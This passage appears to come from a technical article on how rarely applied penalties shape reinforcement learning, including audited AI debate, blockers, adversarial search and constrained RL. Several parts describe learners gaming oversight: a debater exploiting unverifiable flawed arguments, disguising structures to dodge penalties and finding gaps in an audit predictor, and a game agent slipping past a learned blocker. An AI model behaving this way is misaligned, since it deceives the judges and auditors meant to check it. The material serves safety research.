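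The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, can be used to divide the penalty among the turns. Each turn's share is its average effect on the result over all the orders in which the turns could be added. If the penalty applies only when turns 4 and 11 are both present, each takes half of it, 100, and the other turns take nothing. Calculating the shares exactly for 20 turns would require scoring about a million versions of the argument, each with a different set of turns left out. SCAR, a method in Zhang's survey, approximates the shares from a sample.

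Even a penalty on the right step may teach the debater little if it cannot tell its false step from its true ones. It cannot tell them apart in the example of the large number N, so penalizing the false claim also makes true claims of the same kind less likely. The debater can, however, control whether it divides the problem into claims that nobody can check.

A penalty on the whole transcript also applies to the debater's choice of argument structure, but a penalty on the false claim alone does not. Suppose the debater chooses a structure at turn 1, and half of the arguments with that structure are flawed. If every turn is penalized, that choice gets −0.5 on average. If only the turn with the false claim is penalized, the choice keeps the judge's reward and gets +0.5, so training encourages it. Penalizing all turns up to the false claim also gives −0.5.

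The trainer could also penalize the structure without waiting for an audit. A penalty of 2 on every such argument gives the flawed ones the same average reward of −1 as the severe scheme, without the noise from audits. But sound arguments with the same structure would also lose 2, even though audits would not have penalized them. The debater would then stop defending true conclusions that have no simpler argument, and it might learn to disguise the structure.

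*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to separate the two cases. When a debater divides a problem into smaller ones, its opponent may challenge it to solve related problems that the opponent has built around a known solution. For N, the opponent could multiply two large primes of its own and ask which of two ranges contains the smaller one. A debater that cannot answer probably has no basis for its claims about N either, and the trainer could penalize it for making them. The post describes this as one possible approach that works for some problems but not others.

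## Can rare penalties be made common during training?

A trainer can also keep the size of the penalty the same and change how often the learner encounters it. This is easiest in a simulator, where the trainer can set how often storms and broken cables occur.

### Raising the rate and correcting for it

If a rare event has true probability p and the trainer simulates it with probability p̂, averages over the simulation will be wrong. To correct them, the trainer multiplies each episode that contains the event by

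p / p̂

and every other episode by (1 − p)/(1 − p̂). Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The average gradient stays the same, but the event now appears in nearly every batch.

Suppose the trainer wants to keep the severe scheme's averages but audit half of the debates instead of 1%. Importance sampling multiplies the fine by a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which reduces it from 200 to 4. The judge's reward doesn't depend on the audit, so it needs no weight. The result is exactly the mild scheme, with 500 audits per 1,000 debates. Importance sampling therefore saves no resources when auditing is the part that takes the most. It helps when the rare event is something like a storm, which takes no more computation to simulate than a calm day.

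### Results in simulators

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, studied events that happen regardless of what the learner does. They assumed that the trainer knows the event's true probability and can change it in the simulator. Random audits meet these conditions. Their method estimates the rare event's share of the total value and simulates the event with that probability. For a flawed argument under the severe scheme, audited cases contribute −1.99 to the average reward and the others +0.99. Ignoring signs, the audited share is about two thirds, so this method would use even more audits than the mild scheme.

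A test of the method used a simulated telecommunications network joining ten cities, in which each link failed about once every four years and undelivered traffic carried a very large penalty. The method automatically raised each link's simulated failure rate to about once every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value converged quickly, while ordinary learning gave noisy estimates that reached the same value only in longer runs. A fixed policy managed the network throughout, so the experiment tested how well the method can evaluate a policy, not whether it can learn a better one.

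*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) extended the idea to policy gradients. It learns the policy and the simulated probability together, choosing the probability that makes the gradient least noisy. In one test, a car had to climb out of a valley, and in 1% of episodes the landscape shifted and all penalties became 1,000 times larger. Ordinary training improved only on the normal episodes, so its average result barely changed. OFFER raised the share of rare episodes to about 80%, or about 90% when the policy couldn't observe which kind of episode it was in, and its average result was far better. It learned the normal episodes more slowly, at least at first.

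The simulated ant experiment by Paul and colleagues, described earlier, gave a similar result for a rare penalty. *FIRE* (2022) applies the same weighting to rare failures in edge computing, where small servers near the users do the computing.

In principle, a trainer could also use importance sampling to make flawed arguments more common, so that each audit is more likely to find a flaw. But the policy writes an argument token by token, and the argument's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each of 1,000 tokens is only 1% more likely under the true policy than under the one that wrote the text, the weight is about 21,000. Corso and colleagues note that earlier adaptive versions of importance sampling scale poorly to long sequences. Correct weights also bring back the fading gradient, however many flaws the trainer samples, because they shrink each flaw's effect in proportion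 to how much it was oversampled.

### Why a learner forgets what it avoids

Penalties that are common early in training become rare again if they work, because the learner stops producing the behaviour that triggers them. Training on its other behaviour continues to change the same neural network, and these changes can bring the old mistake back. A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, since a penalty that never occurs contributes nothing to the gradient.

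*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the problem with a simple game. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far to the right. DQN, the Atari program described earlier, quickly learned to stay away from the edge, but with further training it came to always move right and fell again. DQN learns from a store of recent experience, and once that store no longer contained any falls, nothing discouraged it from going over the edge.

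Policy-gradient methods have the same problem. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used A3C, a policy-gradient method that also uses a critic, to train a program to play the video game *Pong*. They penalized the program for entering an area near the bottom of the screen, and the penalty was larger than the best score it achieved in a whole episode. The program learned to avoid the area most of the time but never stopped entering it.

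To find out why, they blocked the forbidden moves in another run, still penalized each attempt, and counted the attempts after long training:

| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the policy | On | 0.012 |
| Most likely action | On | 0.079 |
| Sampled from the policy | Off | 0.003 |
| Most likely action | Off | 0 |

Only switching off learning reduced the attempts at forbidden moves. Always taking the most likely action did not reduce them, so random sampling was not the cause. Even after the program had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

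Rare penalties can be made more common in training by storing them and replaying them more often. Lipton and colleagues tried this with DQN, and it didn't help. Replay should be even less effective for a policy gradient. If a flaw has become a hundred times less likely since the trainer penalized it, the correct importance weight for the old debate is 0.01, and PPO's ratio clipping would discard the penalty altogether.

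### Turning a rare penalty into a frequent one

Lipton and colleagues proposed *intrinsic fear*, which uses the stored catastrophes to train a second network to predict the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. Half of this network's training examples are stored states that led to catastrophes and half are stored safe states, so it keeps training on dangerous examples after the learner has begun to avoid them. The trainer multiplies the predicted probability by a constant λ and subtracts the result from the learner's target at every step. The learner then receives a small penalty whenever it approaches danger, instead of a large one when a catastrophe occurs.

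On the hill, programs trained this way stopped falling within 14 runs. They scored higher than ordinary DQN in the Atari games *Asteroids* and *Seaquest*. They also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often. The warning also had to come early enough. In a test that involved balancing a pole on a cart, a network that predicted danger only five steps ahead often gave its warning too late to save the pole.

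They also proved that the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε if ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε. Some methods still store safe and unsafe examples separately, including the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026).

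For debates, the trainer could train a network on audit results to estimate the probability F that an argument is flawed, and then subtract 2F from every argument's reward, since the expected fine for a flaw is 2. With a perfect predictor, every flawed argument would earn exactly −1, without noise from the audit draw. But if the predictor gives a new kind of flaw a probability below one half, that flaw earns more than 0, and training encourages it.

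A small number of audits could correct such errors. Let y be 1 if an argument is flawed and 0 if it is honest. The trainer audits 1% of arguments and adds 200(y − F) to the charge for each of those. The average charge is then

2F + 0.01 × 200(y − F) = 2y

which is correct no matter how bad the predictor is. The standard deviation of the charge is 19.9 times the predictor's error, |y − F|. An error of 0.1 would therefore give about the same noise as the mild scheme with one-fiftieth as many audits. (This is a calculation, not an experimental result. Statisticians call the technique a *control variate*.) Flaws that the predictor misses would still meet only rare, large corrections, which normalization and clipping can shrink as they do any other rare fine.

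### Blocking the action instead

In the main scheme tested by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched every frame for about four and a half hours and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. A safe action replaced it, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Because the blocker stays active, the learner can forget a danger without causing harm.

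No catastrophes occurred in *Pong* or in *Space Invaders*, where the program was not allowed to shoot its own barriers. The *Pong* blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other programs, including a program that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden area.

It worked less well in *Road Runner*, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of this level, which earns more points than continuing to a harder one. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the top of the screen to a corner and wait there for its pursuer. The blocker had apparently not learned to recognise this situation, and deaths rose almost to the rate without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the blocker.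 This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

Training could lead a debater to gaps in a predictor of audit results in the same way.

Collecting the training examples can also take a lot of work. The *Pong* blocker needed only 120 examples of catastrophes, which took about four hours to collect because the untrained program attempted one every 166 frames. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the same number from a program that already avoided the forbidden area would have taken 110 days. In the debate example, finding 120 flaws takes about 1,200 random audits when 10% of arguments are flawed and 120,000 when 0.1% are. The trainer should therefore collect these examples early.

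### Searching for catastrophes

A trainer can also use a second program, an *adversary*, to find situations in which the learner fails. AI safety researchers described a general version of this in 2016. They defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once, and assumed that a reviewer can recognise one in any transcript, including transcripts of invented situations. Before each real episode, the adversary plays the part of the environment and tries to make the learner cause a catastrophe. If it succeeds, the trainer adds the transcript to the learner's training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. Once the adversary has failed a fixed number of times, the learner goes on to a real episode.

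Ordinary rewards in this scheme lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of −1 is mild, but it doesn't have to be large because the search makes it frequent. If the adversary could try every possible situation, a competent learner would eventually stop causing catastrophes, provided that some policy avoids them all. But the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of an episode, so a practical adversary can try only a few. If one attempt in 1,000 would succeed, the adversary still has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

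A bandit version of the problem shows how good the search has to be. The learner tries several options during a test phase and must then commit to one. The trainer has a guess about which inputs cause catastrophes, tests the options on those inputs, and corrects the results with importance weights. Suppose at least one option is safe, and the guess gives every dangerous input at least 1/a of its true share of the danger. The trainer can then cap the weighted penalty at

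a(b + ε)

where b is the largest ordinary reward and ε is how far below the best option the trainer is willing to end up. With a = 2, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 2.2. Compared with a penalty of 200 and ordinary sampling, the guarantee requires about 4,000 times fewer trials. The real saving is probably smaller, because the bound for ordinary sampling doesn't take into account how seldom the penalty occurs. But if the guess leaves out a dangerous input entirely, no value of a is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds.

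In debate, the adversary could choose the questions and the opponent's arguments. A reviewer would have to audit the debater's reply in each attempt, so the search would require many audits. The search also wouldn't help with flaws that the reviewer cannot find.

### Amplifying a language model's rare failures

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) introduces RePULSe, a method that looks for bad answers to existing prompts, whereas an adversary changes the prompts. RePULSe trains a second language model to write answers that the learner might give but that a reward model scores low. Each update to the learner combines an ordinary policy-gradient step with a step that makes these bad answers less likely.

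The second step uses the bad answers at their inflated frequency, whereas importance sampling would scale them back down to their true frequency. Suppose half of the arguments it uses are flawed, while the debater's own flaw rate is 0.1%. In the one-parameter example, the second step then pushes against the flaw with a strength of about 0.5 times a weight the trainer chooses, compared with about 0.001 for the ordinary gradient. Omitting that scaling changes the objective, so too large a weight could lower the average reward.

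In a test with two-token answers, the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a model would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first, but little after that. RePULSe reduced it much further at almost the same average reward. The researchers also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe again gave fewer very bad answers for a given average reward, at least when such answers were already rare. It also appeared to make the models harder to attack with adversarial prompts, though this test used only ten prompts.

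In these larger tests, the reward model used for training also decided which answers counted as very bad, so the results can't show whether the models learned to exploit its errors. RePULSe also needs about twice as many samples per update. With weaker KL regularization, when training was still far from finished, it did worse than ordinary methods given the same number of samples. Zhao and colleagues expect the second model to struggle more to find bad answers if the first rarely gives any.

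Other recent methods make rare failures more common solely to estimate their probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change a model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, then use importance sampling to estimate its original probability. In the tests whose results were easiest to verify, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million.

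In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to write more secure code, then reversed the effect of the fine-tuning on its token probabilities until insecure code became common. They extrapolated the trend in the failure rate to estimate how often the fine-tuned model and its predecessor fail, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. Importance sampling from the same outputs was less reliable when failures could take several forms. Its estimate was 1.3% of the directly counted rate in one task and 11 times that rate in another, because the altered model rarely wrote the kinds of failure that mattered. A trainer who penalized only the altered model's failures could miss the same kinds.

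RePULSe would not work on the debate example without changes. Its second model learns to produce answers with low scores, but the judge gives honest arguments 0 and flawed ones 1, so the second model would learn to write honest arguments and the trainer would penalize them. The trainer would have to replace the judge's score with one from a predictor trained on audits, and the second model would then mostly produce the kinds of flaw that earlier audits had found.

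## Can a limit on the violation rate replace a fixed penalty?

A trainer who makes a rare penalty common must still choose its size. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the trainer instead sets a limit on how often a fault may happen, and an automatic rule adjusts the penalty during training until the learner stays within that limit.

Good penalties are hard to find by hand. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while following extra rules, and tried fixed penalties between 0.1 and 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the agent only had to keep a marker in view 90% of the time, every penalty they tried was enough to enforce the rule. When it also had to stay off lava 99% of the time, only 2 of 49 combinations of penalties gave a policy that followed both rules and did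 the task well. With a third rule about running out of energy, none of 343 combinations did.

### A fine whose size training finds

Let the cost C be 1 if an episode breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the policy π is then the violation rate, J_C(π). If J_R(π) is the average reward and d is the limit, the problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The standard method combines the two into one function, the *Lagrangian*:

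L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which is never negative. The trainer alternates between two updates. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient step with R − λC as the reward. The second changes the multiplier according to the violation rate Ĵ_C measured in the latest batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d))

where η is the multiplier's own learning rate. The multiplier rises while the learner breaks the limit and falls while it stays below.

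In the debate example, λ is the expected fine for a flaw, so it has to exceed the judge's reward of 1 before training discourages flaws. KL regularization changes the value needed. If the reference policy writes flawed arguments 10% of the time and β is 0.1, λ must be about 1.47 to hold flaws to 0.1%. A trainer who sets the fine by hand would need to know this number, but adjusting λ during training can find it.

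The rule doesn't specify how often to audit. If the trainer audits 1% of debates, each flaw found has to count as 100 flaws in the measured rate, so a λ of 2 means a fine of 200, as in the severe scheme.

### What sparse violations do to the multiplier

Suppose the limit is 0.001, each batch has 256 episodes, and the trainer checks every episode for violations. A policy exactly at the limit will have no violations in about 77% of batches (0.999^256 ≈ 0.77). A single violation gives a measured rate of 1/256, about four times the limit. The multiplier falls by 0.001η in most batches and rises by at least 0.0029η in the others. These changes cancel on average, but a single batch rarely gives a useful estimate of the violation rate.

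The multiplier also rises much faster than it falls, because the measured rate can be far above 0.001 but never more than 0.001 below it. With η at 0.5 and 10% of arguments flawed, λ goes from 0 to 1 in about 20 batches. If it overshoots by 1, bringing it back down takes 2,000 batches without a violation. Meanwhile, the excess penalty can discourage habits that are usually harmless but sometimes lead to flaws, such as writing long arguments.

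Auditing only 1% of the episodes makes the measured violation rates far more extreme. If a policy's true rate is at the limit, the audit detects a violation in about one batch in 390, and the measured rate for that batch is 39%.

Averaging over more episodes gives a better estimate but takes time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001, a trainer needs about 3,000 checked episodes in a row without a violation. This takes 12 batches if the trainer checks every episode, and about 300,000 episodes at an audit rate of 1%. The policy keeps changing during that time unless the trainer pauses training.

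Some software updates the multiplier with Adam, which distorts the readings further. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the gradient. In two of their driving runs, the average cost initially exceeded the limit by 45 and by 150, yet the multiplier λ rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. For the policy exactly at the 0.001 limit, a first step of fixed size would lower a positive multiplier 77% of the time and raise it 23% of the time, so the changes would no longer cancel. Later steps also depend on Adam's running averages, which restore some of the difference in size between steps.

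### When the checker is wrong

A multiplier needs a checker that measures the violation rate accurately, and a checker can rank answers well but still get that rate wrong. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests about images, with limits of 10% each on harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. The checker, another language model, overstated the rate of these refusals by 16 percentage points, so even a model that never refused would have appeared to break the limit. The multiplier for refusals rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the true refusal rate was about 2%. This pressure against refusing made the limit on harmful answers harder to meet.

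Han corrected the checker's scores with about 200 labelled answers per question and used the corrected scores for both the penalty and the measured violation rate. Averaged over three runs, the share of harmful answers on new prompts fell from 7.6% to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% for ordinary GRPO without limits.

A limit of 0.1% leaves much less room for auditor error. If an auditor wrongly finds a flaw in 0.2% of sound arguments, every policy appears to exceed the limit, and the multiplier rises to whatever maximum the trainer has set. If the auditor instead misses half of the flaws, the multiplier settles where the true violation rate is 0.2%.

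### Oscillation and delay

Even with accurate measurements, the multiplier reacts late. It adds up past violations, so it is still low when violations start to increase and still high after they have stopped. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that this delay made costs overshoot or oscillate in most of the simulated robot tasks they tried. In one run with a four-legged robot, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart.

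A strict limit makes this worse, as the one-parameter debater shows. Its flaw rate oscillates around the limit without settling, even with exact gradients and small steps. With learning rates of 0.05 for the policy and 0.5 for the multiplier λ, one small oscillation takes about 440 updates at a limit of 10% and about 40,000 at 0.1%, because the policy gradient shrinks as flaws become rare and the policy responds more slowly to changes in λ.

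Making the multiplier react faster is not a simple fix. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian is zero whenever the cost is below the limit and the largest allowed value whenever it is above. This holds even if the trainer knows the cost exactly. Their method computes a multiplier that changes smoothly and can start to rise before the average cost reaches the limit. With PPO, it earned more reward than a human baseline while meeting the cost limits in 6 of 18 settings of a first-person game benchmark, but those limits allowed an average cost of 5 or 50 per episode, so violations were common.

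### Controlling the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treated the multiplier as an engineer would treat a heater's thermostat. Their *PID controller* (proportional, integral and derivative) sets

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ, kept at or above zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K set the strength of each term. The usual multiplier has only the integral term (I). The proportional term (Δ) responds at once, and the derivative term (∂) responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

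Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation in their tests and kept rewards high over a wide range of K_I. A very large K_I also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot. They set limits of 25 to 200 cost units per episode of 1,000 steps, so each batch contained many costly events, but they still had to smooth the proportional and derivative terms because of noise.

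When violations are sparse, the proportional term would mostly pass noise on to λ. The debater settles fastest without oscillating when K_P is about 70 at a limit of 10% and about 6,300 at a limit of 0.1%. At 6,300, a single violation in a batch of 256 raises λ by about 25. If the trainer uses the same batch to update the policy, as Stooke and colleagues do, every violation increases its own penalty by this amount. The controller then acts much like a large fixed penalty and pushes the violation rate well below the limit.

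Other researchers have had less success with PID control. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary multiplier on its tasks, even after much tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test environments, warns that the multiplier oscillates if the proportional constant is too large and reacts slowly if it is too small. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a newer controller that also estimates and compensates for outside disturbances. PID control and the ordinary update are both special cases of this controller.

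An *augmented Lagrangian* speeds up the response to a violation by adding a penalty proportional to its square. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a network that gives a separate multiplier for every situation. When the policy exceeds the limit by F, the effective penalty weight rises from λ to λ + ρF, where ρ sets the strength of the squared term. If violations remain large, training increases ρ, up to a maximum. The paper proves that the multipliers converge, under assumptions that include an exactly solved policy update and a convex problem.

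For a single limit on the violation rate, ρF does the same job as the proportional term in a PID controller, so it has the same problem when a batch contains one violation or none.

### When group normalization changes the multiplier

A trainer who uses GRPO also has to decide when to normalize. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compare two ways. The obvious one is to combine the reward and the cost into one score for each answer,

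S = λ_R·R − λ·C

where λ_R is the weight of the reward, and then normalize S within the group. Let Z_R and Z_C be the reward and the cost after normalizing each one separately, and let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations within the group. The advantage is then

A = (λ_R·σ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λ·σ_C/σ_S)·Z_C

The effective multiplier is therefore λσ_C/σ_S, which depends on the other answers in the group. Suppose half of 16 answers succeed and one breaks the rule. Then σ_R is 0.5 and σ_C is 0.24, so with equal weights the reward counts about twice as much as the cost. As λ grows, the cost accounts for most of σ_S, so the effective multiplier approaches 1.

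In Han's experiment the multiplier λ cancelled out. The reward for answering a harmful request was 1 − C, where C is the harm score. Subtracting the penalty λC gave 1 − (1 + λ)C, and normalization removed the factor 1 + λ. The multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 with no benefit, and the model gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the test prompts, compared with 8.9% without a limit.

Girgis and colleagues propose normalizing the reward and the cost separately and combining them afterwards:

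A = λ_R·Z_R − λ·Z_C

GDPO uses the same order, but here training adjusts the weights. Raising λ now always strengthens the cost relative to the reward. The method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, because the normalization still rescales each part.

They also make λ_R and all the multipliers add up to one, following Roy and colleagues, who found that when the learner is slow to satisfy a rule, that rule's multiplier can otherwise grow large enough to destabilize training. With this constraint, a lone violation in a group of 16 changes the advantage by at most 3.87. The cost can still outweigh the reward by any factor, because λ_R can shrink towards zero.

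### Results of Constrained GRPO

The first test was a grid of 100 squares, a fifth of them lava. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with a limit of 1% on each fault. When the researchers combined reward and cost before normalizing, both fault rates dropped close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. When they normalized the two separately, the fault rates rose towards 1%, the agent reached the goal more often, and the five runs were more consistent.

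The other tests used language models. In NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, a model with 3 billion parameters planned a car's path, with separate 1% limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the main reward was for short answers. Wrong answers counted as violations, with limits of 25%, 10% and 5% for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the driving score, which runs from 0 to 1, and the share of correct mathematics answers.

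| Method | Driving, real scenes | Driving, synthetic scenes | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 3B | Maths, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | – | – | – |
| GRPO, any violation sets the reward to 0 | 0.612 | 0.381 | – | – | – |
| PPO, any violation sets the reward to 0 | 0.589 | 0.415 | – | – | – |
| GDPO | – | – | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.737 | 0.536 | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
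| GRPO with multipliers, combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| GRPO with multipliers, normalized separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

Separate normalization beat combining first in every column, and the driving runs show why. When the researchers combined first, the multiplier for leaving the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still exceeded the limit on doing so and kept improving its progress along the route. With separate normalization, the model responded to the same multiplier within about 1,000 steps.

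Both methods that used the hard penalty, which sets the reward to zero after any violation, scored below the starting model. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since a path with one fault gets the same reward as a path with several. This is only indirect evidence about rare, very large penalties, because the hard penalty never takes away more than the reward itself and violations were common. In real scenes, the starting model left the drivable area 21% of the time.

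The limits held less well on new problems. Even with separate normalization, the driving model caused collisions in 4.3% of the real test scenes and left the drivable area in 7.2%, against limits of 1%. In mathematics, the models met their limits on the training problems, but their shares of wrong answers on the test were 28.8%, 19.8% and 11.3%. A multiplier adjusts only to the episodes in which violations are measured, so a trainer still needs to test the final policy separately.

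### Groups without a violation

If no sample in a group breaks the rule, every cost is 0 and so is the normalized cost, however the trainer combines reward and cost. At a violation rate of 0.1%, this happens in 98.4% of groups of 16. Raising the multiplier adds no penalty in those groups.

The two designs still treat such groups differently. If the trainer combines reward and penalty before normalizing, normalization restores the reward to full strength, so λ has no effect. If it normalizes them separately and the weights add up to one, a high λ at least weakens the reward, so that at λ = 0.9 these groups push the policy towards higher reward only a tenth as strongly. This matters for audited debates, where a group with no detected flaw may contain flaws that the audit missed.

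*SafeDojo* (2026) avoids most empty groups by using a predicted cost. It trains a robot arm inside a learned video simulator, where a small network estimates the probability of contact with an obstacle at every step. The cost of an attempt is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so two attempts without a collision can still have different costs. Using this cost with Constrained GRPO raised the share of tasks completed without a collision by 8.25 percentage points over the best alternative, on the kind of obstacle layout used in training. However, the predictor needed 750 recorded collisions for each set of four tasks, and the limit of 0.2 applied to its scores, not to actual collisions.

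### What a limit on the average leaves open

The strictest limit in these experiments is 1%. In the grid test, each update used 64 episodes. If the limit applies to whole episodes, a policy with a violation rate of exactly 1% would have no violations in 53% of updates, and one at 0.1% would have none in 94%. Success at 1% is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work at 0.1%, where most of the difficulties with sparse violations begin.

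A limit also allows some violations by design. In the debate example, flawed arguments earn more than honest ones, so the best policy under a limit of 0.1% uses them in exactly 0.1% of debates, or 1,000 in a million. The agent in the grid likewise stepped in lava as often as its limit allowed. Setting the limit to zero prevents this, but then the multiplier can never fall, so each detected violation or false alarm raises the penalty permanently.

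If violations differ in severity, the trainer can give each one a severity score and limit the average score per episode instead of the violation rate. But over a million episodes, one disaster with a score of 1,000 produces the same average as 1,000 faults with a score of 1, so the limit treats them as equal.

The average cost can stay within a limit even when many episodes exceed it. On a simulated racing track, Tetteh and Fleming set a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode. Two groups of runs ended training with averages of 22.5 and 20.9, but in later tests about 18% of episodes in each group exceeded 25, and 8.0% and 2.5%, respectively, exceeded 100. None of the policies completed the first stage of the track, so Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from these figures.

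*Saute RL* gives similar figures for a simulated car that drives to a goal past hazards:

| Training method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| Multiplier with PID control | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Method aimed at the worst outcomes | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |

PID control gave a lower average cost than the ordinary multiplier, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse.

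## Can a learner be trained on its worst outcomes instead of its average?

A trainer who cares mainly about the worst episodes can make the objective depend directly on them, instead of limiting an average penalty. Investors have long judged portfolios by risk as well as average profit, and researchers have adapted several of their risk measures to reinforcement learning.

### Three measures of risk

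The oldest approach subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return, where the *return* is the total reward of an episode. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, derived a policy gradient for objectives of this family, such as maximizing the average return J while keeping its variance V below a limit. The gradient of the variance is

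∇V = E[R² ∇ log p(τ)] − 2J ∇J

Squaring the return makes rare penalties even noisier, because a return of −199 enters this formula as 39,601. Many versions of the problem are also computationally intractable, even for a trainer who knows exactly how the environment works, so Tamar and colleagues settled for local optima.

*Exponential utility*, which Howard and Matheson proposed for sequential decisions in 1972, replaces the average return with

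−(1/k) ln E[exp(−kR)]

A larger k gives more weight to bad outcomes, and as k approaches zero the expression approaches the plain average. Tamar and colleagues object that people have no intuition for choosing k.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 0.05 the learner maximizes the average return over its worst 5% of episodes, and at α = 1 it maximizes the ordinary average.

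The table applies these measures to two gambles, one with a 1% chance of losing 100 and the other with a 1% chance of winning 100. In both, the outcome is otherwise 0.

| Objective | 1% chance of losing 100 | 1% chance of winning 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −1 | +1 |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | −10.9 | −8.9 |
| Exponential utility, k = 0.01 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| Exponential utility, k = 0.1 | −54 | +0.1 |
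| CVaR, α = 0.05 | −20 | 0 |

Unusually good outcomes raise variance, as do bad ones, so under the second objective a free chance of winning 100 scores lower than getting nothing. Exponential utility gives both gambles the correct sign, but its value for the losing gamble changes about thirtyfold when k changes tenfold. The winnings don't affect CVaR, and its parameter is easy to interpret. Most recent work on rare disasters uses CVaR.

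### From CVaR to a policy gradient

The *α-quantile* of the returns, q, is the value that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. If returns vary continuously, CVaR is the average of all returns at or below q. This shortcut fails when many episodes have the same return. In the losing gamble, the 5% quantile is 0 and every episode returns 0 or less, so the shortcut averages all episodes and gives −1 instead of −20.

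Rockafellar and Uryasev published a form in 2000 that works in both cases:

CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[(y − R)₊] }

Here (y − R)₊ is the amount by which the return R falls short of y, or zero if it doesn't. The best y is the quantile. For the losing gamble, y = 0 gives the correct value, −(1/0.05) × 0.01 × 100 = −20.

For a fixed y, the best policy is the one with the highest average of min(R, y). CVaR training is therefore ordinary training with every return capped at y. Unlike the reward clipping described earlier, this cap removes only gains above y and leaves fines at full size.

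The score function from the first section turns the capped objective into a gradient. The quantile changes as the policy changes, but at the best y the objective is flat in y, so this movement adds nothing to the gradient. With N sampled episodes and the batch's own quantile q̂, the estimate is

(1/(αN)) · Σ (Rᵢ − q̂) ∇ log p(τᵢ), summed over episodes with Rᵢ ≤ q̂

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published this estimator in 2015. The table shows what each episode contributes in a batch of 100 when α is 0.05 and the sixth-lowest return is 3.

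| Return | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|
| −40 | −8.4 |
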